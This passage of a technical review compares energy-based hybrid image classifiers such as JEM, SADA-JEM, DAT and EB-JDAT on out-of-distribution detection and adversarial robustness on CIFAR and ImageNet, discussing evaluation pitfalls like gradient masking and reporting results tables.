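For logits of (2, 0), a gradient step on the logits changes the energy score in proportion to 0.88 − 0.79 = 0.09 if the first class is correct, and 0.12 − 0.79 = −0.67 if the second is. Training therefore raises the score of images that the network already labels correctly, which late in training means nearly all training images. This is a tendency of gradient descent, and the loss does not tie the score to how common an image is. Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as provably aligned with the density of the inputs, but this argument does not support a claim that strong.

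They report the AUROC and the *FPR95*, which is the share of unfamiliar images that pass the detector when its threshold lets through 95% of the familiar ones. A lower FPR95 is better. The table gives averages over six sets of unfamiliar images.

| Training data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 51.0% | 0.909 | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy score | 33.0% | 0.919 | 5.16% |
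| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance | 37.1% | 0.933 | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 8.5% | 0.983 | 5.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy fine-tuning | 3.3% | 0.989 | 4.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence | 80.4% | 0.755 | 24.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy score | 73.6% | 0.796 | 24.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis distance | 54.0% | 0.841 | 24.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 58.1% | 0.852 | 24.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy fine-tuning | 47.6% | 0.885 | 24.58% |

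The energy score improves on softmax confidence mainly at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it lowers the false positive rate at that threshold (FPR95) by 18 percentage points but raises the AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, by only 0.01. When the unfamiliar images come from SVHN, the FPR95 falls from 48.5% to 35.6%, but the AUROC also falls, from 0.919 to 0.910. With 100 classes, the energy score still accepts nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar images as in-distribution at the 95% threshold.

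The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. It has a higher AUROC than the energy score on both data sets, though Liu and colleagues point out that it needs tuning and extra data.

On the datasets from the JEM paper, an ordinary classifier's energy score reaches 0.91 on SVHN, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.78 on CelebA. JEM's best single score, its confidence, reaches 0.89, 0.87 and 0.79. JEM's advantage over an ordinary classifier on CelebA nearly disappears when the classifier uses the energy score.

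### Fine-tuning with outliers

The last row for each data set in the table comes from a second method, which trains on examples of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, with the settings that Liu and colleagues chose, the loss for a labelled image x and an outlier x° is

$$-\log p(y|x) + 0.1\left[\max(0,\, 23 - \text{LSE}(x))^2 + \max(0,\, \text{LSE}(x^\circ) - 5)^2\right]$$

It penalizes familiar images that score below 23 and outliers that score above 5. It would therefore penalize both the photograph (11.19) and the house number (7.11) from the earlier example.

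This loss resembles the generative part of the JEM loss, but the outliers are photographs scraped from the web, with images of the CIFAR classes removed, so training needs no sampler. The penalties are zero once the scores are on the right side of their margins, whereas JEM's loss can fall without limit. Fine-tuning takes ten epochs, about six minutes on one GPU.

Outlier Exposure, an earlier method, uses the same outliers but trains the network to give them equal probabilities for all classes. Energy fine-tuning outperforms it on both data sets. Fine-tuning slightly lowers the classification error on CIFAR-10 and slightly raises it on CIFAR-100.

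Fine-tuning on outliers from one source also helps detect images from other sources, since none of the six test sets is the collection used for training, but the gain is uneven. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, fine-tuning cuts the FPR95 on house numbers from 85.8% to 29.0%. On resized indoor and outdoor scenes from the LSUN data set, it cuts the FPR95 only from 79.5% to 64.8%, while the Mahalanobis distance achieves 21.2% without any fine-tuning.

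SADA-JEM is the only hybrid that comes close to energy fine-tuning. Its density scores on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CelebA are 0.98, 0.92 and 0.95, compared with 0.99, 0.94 and 1.00 for energy fine-tuning. It trains without outliers, which is useful when suitable ones can't be collected. Training takes about 22 passes through the network per iteration for 200 epochs. Yang and colleagues don't include the energy score of a plain classifier trained with SAM, the optimizer they use, so part of SADA-JEM's lead over ordinary classifiers may come from SAM.

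### Why the same quantity worked worse in JEM

JEM's density score differs from the energy score only by log Z, a constant that can't change any ranking. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), one reviewer asked why the score nevertheless reached 0.67 on SVHN in one paper and about 0.91 in the other. The reviewer raised the paper's rating after the authors replied.

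The formula is the same, so the cause must lie in how the two networks learned their logits. As a by-product of training an ordinary classifier, gradient descent raises the log-sum-exp of images the network recognizes, and only mistakes push it down. JEM's generative term acts directly on the log-sum-exp, pulling it towards the same value for real images and samples. If the samples are good, the result is a density, which tends to be high for smooth images. If they are poor, the result is a distorted density. Either way, the network loses the signal that made the classifier's score useful.

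HDGE fits this account, because it does not train on generated samples and keeps a high AUROC. SADA-JEM does train on them and detects out-of-distribution inputs better than either, so the drop in detection performance is avoidable.

The networks also differ in that the original JEM has no batch normalization and learned from altered images in both terms of its loss. Grathwohl and colleagues could have separated these causes by computing the log-sum-exp of their plain Wide ResNet, but their table lists only its confidence.

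### A replication with two seeds

Grathwohl and colleagues wrote that JEM "consistently assigns higher likelihoods" to familiar data. Knopov found that whether it does so depends on the training run and on when the run is stopped. He compared two SGLD runs that differed only in their random seed, measuring the AUROC against SVHN at seven points in each.

| Epoch, first seed | Accuracy | AUROC | Epoch, second seed | Accuracy | AUROC |
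|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89.8% | 0.486 | 25 | 89.1% | 0.348 |
| 45 | 89.9% | 0.424 | 45 | 90.9% | 0.338 |
| 65 | 92.2% | 0.558 | 65 | 92.6% | 0.544 |
| 85 | 92.1% | 0.418 | 85 | 92.2% | 0.522 |
| 90 | 92.2% | 0.499 | 100 | 92.4% | 0.556 |
| 105 | 92.9% | 0.568 | 105 | 92.4% | 0.580 |
| 115 | 92.5% | 0.497 | 120 | 92.5% | 0.608 |

Seven of the fourteen values are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The second run improves steadily from epoch 85, while the first fluctuates and falls from its best value within ten epochs. The best results, 0.57 and 0.61, are lower than the published 0.67.

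Accuracy does not track these changes in AUROC. In the first run, the network is about as accurate at epoch 85 as at epoch 65, but its AUROC is 0.14 lower. Choosing a good checkpoint would therefore require a set of unfamiliar images, which could instead be used for fine-tuning.

SVHN is the hardest of the five datasets that Knopov tried. The next table compares his two runs, each measured about ten epochs before it diverged, with the energy scores that Liu and colleagues report for their ordinary classifier.

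| Unfamiliar images | JEM, first seed | JEM, second seed | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.640 | 0.624 | 0.87 |
| Textures | 0.725 | 0.735 | 0.852 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.781 | 0.769 | 0.942 |
| iSUN scenes | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.926 |

The networks are not matched, and the ordinary one is about two points more accurate. Still, the gap is at least 0.11 on every set, much larger than the differences between seeds.

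Knopov also tried *refinement*, which starts the sampler at the test image, runs 20 steps and scores the image where the chain ends. Sampling should change a familiar image less than an unfamiliar one. Refinement made detection worse in all ten combinations of checkpoint and data set. At the first run's best checkpoint, the AUROC fell from 0.568 to 0.500 on SVHN and from 0.786 to 0.606 on iSUN. SGLD moves any image towards a higher log-sum-exp, so after 20 steps the scores of unfamiliar images have risen too, and much of the original difference is gone.

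### An independent test of energy-based detectors

Elflein and colleagues asked whether EBMs are generally better detectors than flows. They trained EBMs with SGLD samples, with VERA, and with sliced score matching, which fits the gradient of the log-density without sampling from the model. They compared these with Glow and with the energy score of an ordinary classifier.

Their measure is the *AUC-PR*, or average precision. To compute it, one ranks all the inputs by score, finds for each familiar input the share of familiar inputs among those ranked at or above it, and averages these shares. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, guessing gives 0.5 and a completely reversed ranking gives 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.307. AUC-PR values are not comparable with AUROCs.

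Across all the data sets tested, the EBMs beat the flows by 12% with SGLD and 4% with VERA, but lost to them by 4% with score matching. The EBMs beat the classifier's energy score by 36% to 63%, but that advantage comes largely from small tabular data sets and artificial inputs such as noise. On CIFAR-10 against five sets of real images, the published scores average nearly the same for every method (first column of this table).

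| Method | Trained on images | With labels added | Trained on a classifier's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, SGLD | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| EBM, score matching | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| EBM, VERA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Glow | 0.56 | – | – |
| Classifier's energy score | – | 0.56 | – |

The classifier is a small ten-layer network, so its energy score may be weaker than in a standard Wide ResNet. The comparison also slightly favours methods with more settings to tune, because Elflein and colleagues selected their models using held-out images from two of the out-of-distribution datasets.

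Adding labels as JEM does raised the AUC-PR by a third to a half on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, but had no consistent effect on CIFAR-10. This weakens Grathwohl and colleagues' suggestion that label information explains why JEM detects out-of-distribution inputs better than earlier EBMs.

Labels also hurt detection. Elflein and colleagues' models became worse at rejecting noise and constant images as they put more weight on the classification loss. The density of such a model grows exponentially as an input moves away from the training data, because the logits of a network with standard activations grow linearly. In an extreme case, images of house numbers were left with pixel values between 0 and 255 when the network expected values in a narrow range around zero. On these images, the classifier's energy score has an AUC-PR of 0.307, compared with 1.0 for Glow. The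 energy score ranks every one of them as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 photograph, so a simple preprocessing mistake could make this detector accept any image.

### Densities of features

The last column of the table has by far the highest values. For these, Elflein and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier, then fitted the EBM to the output of its convolutional layers. With SGLD, the AUC-PR against SVHN rose from 0.61 to 0.97. A classifier's features leave out much of the detail about neighbouring pixels that makes densities of raw images unreliable. In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, narrow layers that force an EBM to compress its input also improved the scores on real images by 15% to 20%, without using labels.

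*Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces OpenHybrid, a hybrid model for open-set recognition, in which a system must either name one of the known classes or answer "unknown". An encoder turns the image into features, which go to both a classifier and a residual flow that estimates their density. All three parts train together on the unweighted sum of the classification loss and the flow's loss in bits per dimension. At test time, OpenHybrid applies the same kind of rejection rule as Nalisnick and colleagues, but to the density of the features, and answers "unknown" for any image it rejects.

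OpenHybrid's classifier does not depend on an invertible network, unlike the earlier flow hybrid's, so the encoder can discard detail. Zhang and colleagues report that their model outperforms that hybrid and the softmax-based methods on datasets including SVHN, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and that they never saw it give unknown classes a higher density than known ones. They also found that training the parts together worked better than fitting the flow to a pretrained encoder.

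If an encoder is trained jointly with a classifier and a flow on its features, it can keep lowering the flow's loss without learning anything about the images, unless normalization layers or a penalty on the weights prevent it. Halving all the features doubles their density in each dimension, which lowers the loss by one bit per dimension, and the classifier can double its weights to make exactly the same predictions. A flow trained directly on images does not have this problem. The density of the features also depends on the particular encoder, so it does not measure the density of the image.

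Fitting the density afterwards avoids this because the features are already fixed. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, train a small flow on the features of any pretrained network. After one epoch, it separates ImageNet photographs from pictures of textures with an AUROC of 0.982, which they report as 7.8% above the previous best. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) does the same with an EBM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and matches or beats strong baselines, including one based on the distance to the nearest training images.

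Both methods need only in-distribution images, and neither changes the classifier, so they don't reduce its accuracy. Cook and colleagues claim strong results only for images that are very unlike the training data, such as textures when the training data are photographs of objects. Unknown classes that resemble the known ones, such as CIFAR-100 animals shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, are harder to detect. On these, SADA-JEM's density scores 0.92, which is still among the best results for a method that trains without outliers.

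## Robustness to adversarial examples

An attacker can make a classifier fail even on familiar classes by changing an image slightly, and ordinary networks have almost no resistance to this. When Jiang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier by changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 0.06%.

The usual defence is *adversarial training*, which trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels. JEM training also uses gradients to find inputs and then corrects the network on them, so Grathwohl and colleagues expected that a JEM might be robust too. A hybrid is worth the extra training effort here only if its generative term adds robustness beyond what adversarial training provides.

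### Two kinds of gradient search

Adversarial training looks for the worst input x̂ near each training image x and lowers the loss there:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon} -\log p(y|\hat{x};\theta)\Big]$$

The inner search normally uses *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts at the original image or a random point near it, and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss. Whenever a step goes further than ε from the original image, PGD moves the result back to the edge of the allowed region. The distance can be the largest change to any pixel value (L∞) or the square root of the sum of the squared changes (L2).

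Since −log p(y|x̂) equals LSE(x̂) − f(x̂)[y], a PGD step with step size α is

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} + \alpha \nabla_{\hat{x}}\big[\text{LSE}(\hat{x}) - f(\hat{x})[y]\big]$$

and an SGLD step is the same without the second term but with added noise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model*, therefore treat the attack as a biased sampler for the density that a JEM reads from the logits. Compared with SGLD, the attack also pushes away from the correct label, starts from a real image and has to stay close to it. Wang and colleagues note that training on such images is generally more stable than training a JEM on SGLD samples.

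### Adversarial training as part of the likelihood gradient

They extend the comparison to the weight update. The gradient of the joint log-likelihood raises the correct logit of a real image and lowers a logit of a sample x̂, whose label ŷ comes from the model's own p(y|x̂). Adding and subtracting the logit of the correct class at x̂ splits this gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla f(x)[y] - \nabla f(\hat{x})[\hat{y}] = \underbrace{\nabla f(x)[y] - \nabla f(\hat{x})[y]}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\nabla f(\hat{x})[y] - \nabla f(\hat{x})[\hat{y}]}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

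The contrastive part, averaged over ŷ, equals the gradient of log p(y|x̂) that adversarial training follows. Suppose class 1 is correct, the real image has logits (2, 0), and the attacked image has logits (1, 3), which give class 1 a probability of 0.12. The table shows how each part would change the logits.

| | Class 1, real image | Class 1, attacked image | Class 2, attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
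| Contrastive part | 0 | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| Consistency part | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Whole gradient | +1 | −0.12 | −0.88 |

Adversarial training raises the correct logit of an attacked image, because a slightly altered image of a dog still shows a dog. Energy training lowers all of the image's logits, because it treats the image as one to which the model assigns too high a probability. The two methods therefore share only half of the gradient, and they move the correct logit in opposite directions.

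The same split describes ordinary classifier training. When the real images serve as the samples, the consistency part is zero and the contrastive part is the usual cross-entropy gradient. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary classifiers neither resist attacks nor generate realistic images because they never train on images to which the model assigns high probability.

To test their account, Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the squared difference between f(x)[y] and f(x̂)[y] to adversarial training. They compared it with TRADES, an established variant that penalizes differences between the two images' class probabilities. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy before and after a 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

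| Network | Method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 83.7% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.5% | 54.3% |
| ResNet-18 | With consistency penalty | 81.5% | 55.2% |
| WideResNet-34 | Adversarial training | 86.8% | 53.6% |
| WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 83.4% | 57.0% |
| WideResNet-34 | With consistency penalty | 86.6% | 57.0% |

The penalty raises robust accuracy by about 3 points. This is weaker support for the likelihood account than it seems, because the penalty narrows the gap between the two logits, while the consistency part of the likelihood gradient widens it. The gain shows that treating the two images alike improves robustness.

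Adversarially trained networks can generate images, as the account predicts. On CIFAR-10, a robust ResNet-50 trained with labels reached an FID of 55.9 with Wang and colleagues' best sampling method. Their robust networks trained without labels did better, with 40.3 for a ResNet-50 and 36.4 for a ResNet-18, close to JEM's 38.4. The samples had realistic overall structure, but artifacts in the details were common.

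### JEM's own test

Grathwohl and colleagues attacked the same 300 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images on every model. For each image, they ran PGD for 40 steps from 20 random starting points and used a binary search to find the smallest change that altered the predicted label.

They also tried refinement as a defence, in which the classifier labels the end point of a short SGLD chain that starts at the input. If an attack has moved an image to a region where the model assigns low probability, the sampler should move it back to a probable image nearby. They tested JEM with 0, 1 and 10 refinement steps.

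JEM with no refinement was noticeably more robust than the plain classifier under both distance limits, and each increase in refinement made it more robust. But at many values of ε it was less robust than adversarially trained networks. The comparison somewhat favored those networks, because each was tested on the kind of attack it had trained against, while one JEM was tested on both kinds. With 300 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so only the large gaps between the curves are informative.

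Du and Mordatch's earlier EBM classifies only about half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but it was more robust than the adversarially trained network to attacks that could change pixel values by more than about 18 out of 255. Du and Mordatch had not let the attacker use the gradients of the refinement procedure, so Grathwohl and colleagues repeated the attack with those gradients.

Another experiment started from noise and changed the image until the model was more than 90% confident that it showed a car. The plain classifier reached that confidence on shapeless noise, and an adversarially trained network reached it on images with some structure. With JEM, the images contained recognizable parts of cars. However, JEM is still usually more confident about plain random noise than about photographs, so this result does not show that it generally has low confidence on meaningless images.

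### Why refinement is hard to evaluate

Refinement adds random noise, so the same input can follow a different path each time. An attack based on the gradient through one path may therefore not work on the next. If the attack fails for this reason, the model looks robust, although a more persistent attacker might succeed. Grathwohl and colleagues cite earlier work showing that random defences can give a false sense of security in this way.

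To address this, they averaged the log-probabilities over several runs of the sampler and attacked the average. With one refinement step, 5 runs and 10 runs gave nearly the same result, so they used 5 throughout. They did not repeat the check with 10 refinement steps, where the paths can diverge more, because it would have taken too long.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An attack of 40 steps from 20 starting points needs up to 800 gradients per image. With 5 runs of 10 refinement steps, each gradient passes through 50 sampling steps, so the attack needs up to 40,000 sampling steps per image at a single value of ε. This explains the small test set, and Grathwohl and colleagues lacked the computing power to attack models with more than 10 refinement steps.

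A defence can also withstand gradient-based attacks by making gradients useless, for example if they vanish during backpropagation through the sampler. Two gradient-free attacks, run to check for this, were both less successful than PGD, which suggests that PGD's gradients were informative. This check becomes more important for longer chains, such as those in *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a defence that uses the long-run dynamics of energy-based models. Longer chains give the sampler more time to remove a perturbation, but they make accurate gradients harder to compute, so it becomes difficult to tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

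### Stronger attacks on JEM and SADA-JEM

Researchers now usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. One of them, Square, needs only the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, list AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for an L2 limit of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues give results for an L∞ limit of 8/255. The adversarial training rows use different networks. One is a standard network from the comparison by Yin and colleagues. The other, from Jiang and colleagues, is trained with LAS-AWP, the most robust of the nine adversarial training methods they compare. Neither team mentions any refinement before classification.

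| Model | Accuracy | L2: AutoAttack | L∞: PGD | L∞: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 96.1% | – | 0.06% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| JEM++ | 93.7% | – | – | 41.1% |
| SADA-JEM | 95.5–96.0% | 31.9% | 43.6% | 29.6% |
| Adversarial training (L2) | 92.4% | 75.7% | – | – |
| Adversarial training (L∞, LAS-AWP) | 87.7% | – | 60.2% | 55.5% |

JEM's robustness depends heavily on the kind of attack. An L∞ attack with a limit of 8/255 can change an image by an L2 distance of up to about 1.74, more than three times the L2 attack's limit of 0.5, and JEM classifies few images correctly under the L∞ attack. SADA-JEM is less robust than JEM under the L2 limit but far more robust under the L∞ limit.

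SADA-JEM loses 14 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, while none of the nine adversarial training methods loses more than about 8. PGD alone therefore overstates SADA-JEM's robustness, and it may do the same for other hybrids tested only with PGD.

Under the L2 limit, adversarial training has almost the same clean accuracy as JEM and nearly twice its robust accuracy. The two methods take about the same compute to train, although the adversarially trained network is slightly deeper. Yin and colleagues count a forward pass as 1 unit, a backward pass to the pixels as 1 and a backward pass to the weights as 2. Adversarial training with 10 attack steps takes 23 units per image, or 6,900 over 300 epochs. JEM with 20 sampling steps takes about 46 units per image, or about 6,900 over 150 epochs.

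### Dual adversarial training

Yin and colleagues dropped SGLD and built the generative part out of adversarial training too. Their method, *dual adversarial training* (DAT), adds a robust classification loss to a loss that teaches the network to tell real images from samples:

$$-\log p(y|x_{\text{adv}}) \;-\; \log \sigma(\text{LSE}(x)) \;-\; \log\big(1 - \sigma(\text{LSE}(\hat{x}))\big)$$

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns the log-sum-exp into a probability that the image is real. The attacked image x_adv stays within an L2 distance of 0.5 from a training image. For CIFAR-10, a sample x̂ starts as a photograph from an unrelated collection and is changed by K gradient steps that raise the logit of a randomly drawn label. Each step has length 0.1, with no noise and no limit on the total distance, so 40 steps can move an image up to eight times as far as the attack can.

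The new loss prevents the runaway that ends JEM training. It multiplies each image's effect on the weights by 1 − σ(LSE(x)) for a real image and by σ(LSE(x̂)) for a sample. Samples with a very low log-sum-exp (LSE), like those in Knopov's collapsed runs, therefore have almost no influence, as in ST-JEM, whereas JEM counts them fully.

The trade-off for this stability is that the network no longer learns a density. Yin and colleagues show that, with ideal sampling and unlimited capacity, the log-sum-exp is 0 for every real image and each logit equals log p(y|x). The model can then separate real images from others but cannot distinguish common images from rare ones. HDGE's ideal solution also gives every training image the same density. DAT still generates varied images, probably because the sampler stops long before it converges.

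Training has two stages:

1. Train the network with adversarial training alone, for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10. Batch normalization stays on. Anyone who already has a robust classifier can skip this stage.
2. Freeze the batch normalization statistics, add the generative loss and continue for about 26 epochs on CIFAR-10, or for about one epoch or less on ImageNet.

Separating the stages avoids a conflict, because the generative loss oscillated and did not converge when batch normalization remained active.

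The following table shows the AutoAttack results. The L2 limit is 0.5 for CIFAR and 3.0 for ImageNet, except in the last two rows, which use an L∞ limit of 4/255. The ImageNet images are 256 × 256.

| Data and network | Sampling steps K | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 40 | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.1 |
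| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 50 | 90.7% | 74.7% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | none | 72.2% | 47.8% | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 45 | 65.8% | 45.9% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 50 | 60.1% | 42.6% | 9.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | none | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 30 | 56.0% | 37.1% | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | none | 71.3% | 45.9% | 37.3 |
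| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | 30 | 64.5% | 45.8% | 6.2 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | 65 | 58.8% | 40.7% | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L (L∞) | none | 78.3% | 59.4% | 44.5 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L (L∞) | 110 | 76.6% | 57.9% | 4.1 |

DAT is the first energy-based hybrid with good image quality on full-sized ImageNet photographs, which Yang and colleagues had thought would require a more efficient sampler. Its best model, a ConvNeXt-L trained with L2 attacks, has an FID of 3.29, about the same as the 3.30 of VAR-d16, a specialized image generator.

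Under the L∞ attacks that both models were trained against (the last two rows above), DAT is 1.5 points less robust than the adversarially trained baseline. The main results table of Yin and colleagues shows a large gain in robustness, from 33.4% for the baseline to 56.4% for DAT, but it tests the baseline with L2 attacks even though the baseline was trained against L∞ attacks.

DAT also trains reliably. None of the runs diverged with five seeds on each of three data sets, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by only 0.07 points. The second stage adds 41% to 56% to the compute used for adversarial training on CIFAR and 5% to 36% on ImageNet. It took 10 hours on four MI210 GPUs for CIFAR-10 and 20 hours on eight MI300 GPUs for the largest ImageNet model.

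The unrelated photographs are useful but not essential. When Yin and colleagues started the samples from random noise instead, accuracy and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same, and the FID was 12.0. Starting from noise took 105 sampling steps and a larger batch, because the classifier temporarily collapsed with smaller batches.

### More sampling steps, less robustness

In every DAT network with two values of K, the larger one gives better images but lower accuracy and robustness. The drop in accuracy is greater with more classes, as it was for earlier hybrids. On CIFAR-100, raising K from 45 to 50 improves FID by 1.2 but lowers accuracy by 5.7 points and robust accuracy by 3.4 points.

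Yin and colleagues propose that the generative loss adapts the shared features to the exact distribution of the training images, which helps generation but may not suit a robust classifier. They base this on an experiment that varied only the augmentation in the generative loss, where unaltered images gave lower robust accuracy than randomly cropped ones, with a similar FID. Robust classifiers benefit from strong augmentation, so fitting the features to unaltered images plausibly removes some of that benefit, but the experiment does not rule out other causes.

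Weighting the two losses has the same effect as changing K. With λ at about 0.43, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.0% and FID was 10.0; with λ at about 2.3, they were 75.1% and 8.8. These differences are much smaller than those in VERA, where raising λ from 0.01 to 1 lowered accuracy by 17 points.

Calibration also worsens, except on CIFAR-10, where the expected calibration error falls from 3.4% to 1.7%. On CIFAR-100 it rises from 4.2% to 18.4%, and on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 it rises from 9.2% to 15.0% at K = 15 and 24.6% at K = 30. Yin and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to any of these models.

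### Attacks on the out-of-distribution detector

An attacker can also alter an unfamiliar image so that a detector accepts it. Yin and colleagues changed such images by an L2 distance of up to 1.0 to raise the classifier's confidence, then measured the AUROC again. The table covers models trained on CIFAR-10. RATIO, by Augustin and colleagues, combines adversarial training with a loss that keeps confidence low around unrelated images, and has no generative term.

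| Model | SVHN | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| DAT | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| RATIO | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

After the attack, JEM is more confident on an image of a house number than on a CIFAR-10 image in 93% of pairs, so modelling the inputs did not protect its detector. DAT performs like adversarial training alone. RATIO does better than both because it is trained directly for this task.

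### Narrowing the energy gap

Jiang and colleagues started by measuring the energy gap, which is how much higher an attacked image's energy is than the original's. They found that more robust models had smaller gaps on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Mean energy gap | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.3% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 43.6% |
| Adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.1% |
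| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.1% |

The gap also depends on the scale of the logits. Halving all of a network's logits halves its gap without changing any of its predicted labels, so a small gap alone does not make a model robust.

Their method, EB-JDAT (energy-based joint distribution adversarial training), trains on clean and attacked images together by splitting the joint distribution into three factors:

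$$\log p(x,\tilde{x},y) = \log p(y|\tilde{x},x) + \log p(\tilde{x}|x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term is adversarial training. For the middle term, the method takes five gradient steps to search near each image x for an attacked version x̃ with high energy, then updates the weights to reduce the energy difference between x̃ and x. The last term is JEM's usual generative term, with SGLD samples.

They write the middle term as a density, but it acts more like a consistency penalty. JEM's generative term raises the energy of the images its search finds and lowers that of real ones. The middle term instead lowers the energy of attacked images towards that of the clean ones, so it resembles the penalty that Wang and colleagues added to adversarial training.

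Jiang and colleagues justify the term by arguing that attacks push images into regions of low density, but this need not hold under the model's own density. An attack that raises the cross-entropy loss, LSE(x̂) − f(x̂)[y], at first lowers the log-sum-exp of a correctly classified image, then raises it once the image has crossed into the wrong class. Yin and colleagues describe earlier work in which attacks ended at images with lower energy, and so higher density under the model, than the originals.

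Jiang and colleagues built EB-JDAT on two existing JEMs and tested it with an L∞ limit of 8/255. All the CIFAR-10 networks in this table are WRN-28-10. "Better DM" is adversarial training with a million extra images from a diffusion model. The hours are for one RTX 3090 GPU, and the Better DM figure is extrapolated from the time per batch.

| Method | Accuracy | AutoAttack | FID | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
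| SADA-JEM | 96.0% | 29.6% | 17.4 | – |
| LAS-AWP (adversarial training) | 87.7% | 55.5% | – | – |
| Better DM | 91.1% | 63.4% | – | about 1,438 |
| EB-JDAT on JEM++ | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 | 32 |
| EB-JDAT on SADA-JEM | 90.4% | 66.3% | 27.4 | 67 |

Jiang and colleagues give 68.76% as the AutoAttack result in their introduction, but their results table lists that number under PGD. On CIFAR-100, EB-JDAT reaches 68.4% accuracy and 35.6% robust accuracy, about the same as Better DM. On CIFAR-10, EB-JDAT has more than twice the robust accuracy of SADA-JEM, but its clean accuracy is 5.6 points lower and its FID is worse.

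EB-JDAT has not been scaled to large images. Its largest test used 100 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, where it reached 63.0% accuracy on clean images and 32.4% under AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues report that training on complex data remains unstable, so they recommend building on the more stable JEMs.

Some of their own checks leave some doubt about the robustness figures. For the JEM++ version, they reported accuracy under each of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Two variants of PGD left accuracy at 64.5% and 65.3%, and Square left it at 70.7%. FAB, which also uses gradients, left it at 90.5%, so it fooled the network on essentially no images. FAB's settings may be unsuitable, or the network's gradients may be misleading.

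Jiang and colleagues also attacked the network with images made to fool a different, adversarially trained network. This cut its accuracy to about 39%, compared with 64.9% under a direct PGD attack. An attacker with full access normally does more damage, and the reverse is a well-known warning sign that the direct attack overstates robustness. But TRADES also did much worse on these images (22.6%) than under direct attack, so the images probably had a larger perturbation. Jiang and colleagues do not report its size.

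Other checks give some evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy falls steadily as the allowed perturbation grows, from 80.3% at 4/255 to 2.3% at 32/255, and attacks with more steps reduce accuracy further. A network that appears robust only because its gradients are masked would often fail one of these checks.

### How much the generative term contributes

Both teams removed parts of their method on CIFAR-10, which separates the contribution of the generative term from that of adversarial training.

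| Method and training terms | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAT: adversarial training only | 92.3% | 75.7% | 33.0 |
| DAT: with generative loss, strong augmentation | 92.7% | 75.9% | 15.4 |
| DAT: with generative loss, mild augmentation | 91.9% | 75.7% | 9.1 |
| EB-JDAT: adversarial training only | 89.0% | 63.0% | 173.5 |
| EB-JDAT: with energy-gap term | 89.8% | 64.7% | 42.6 |
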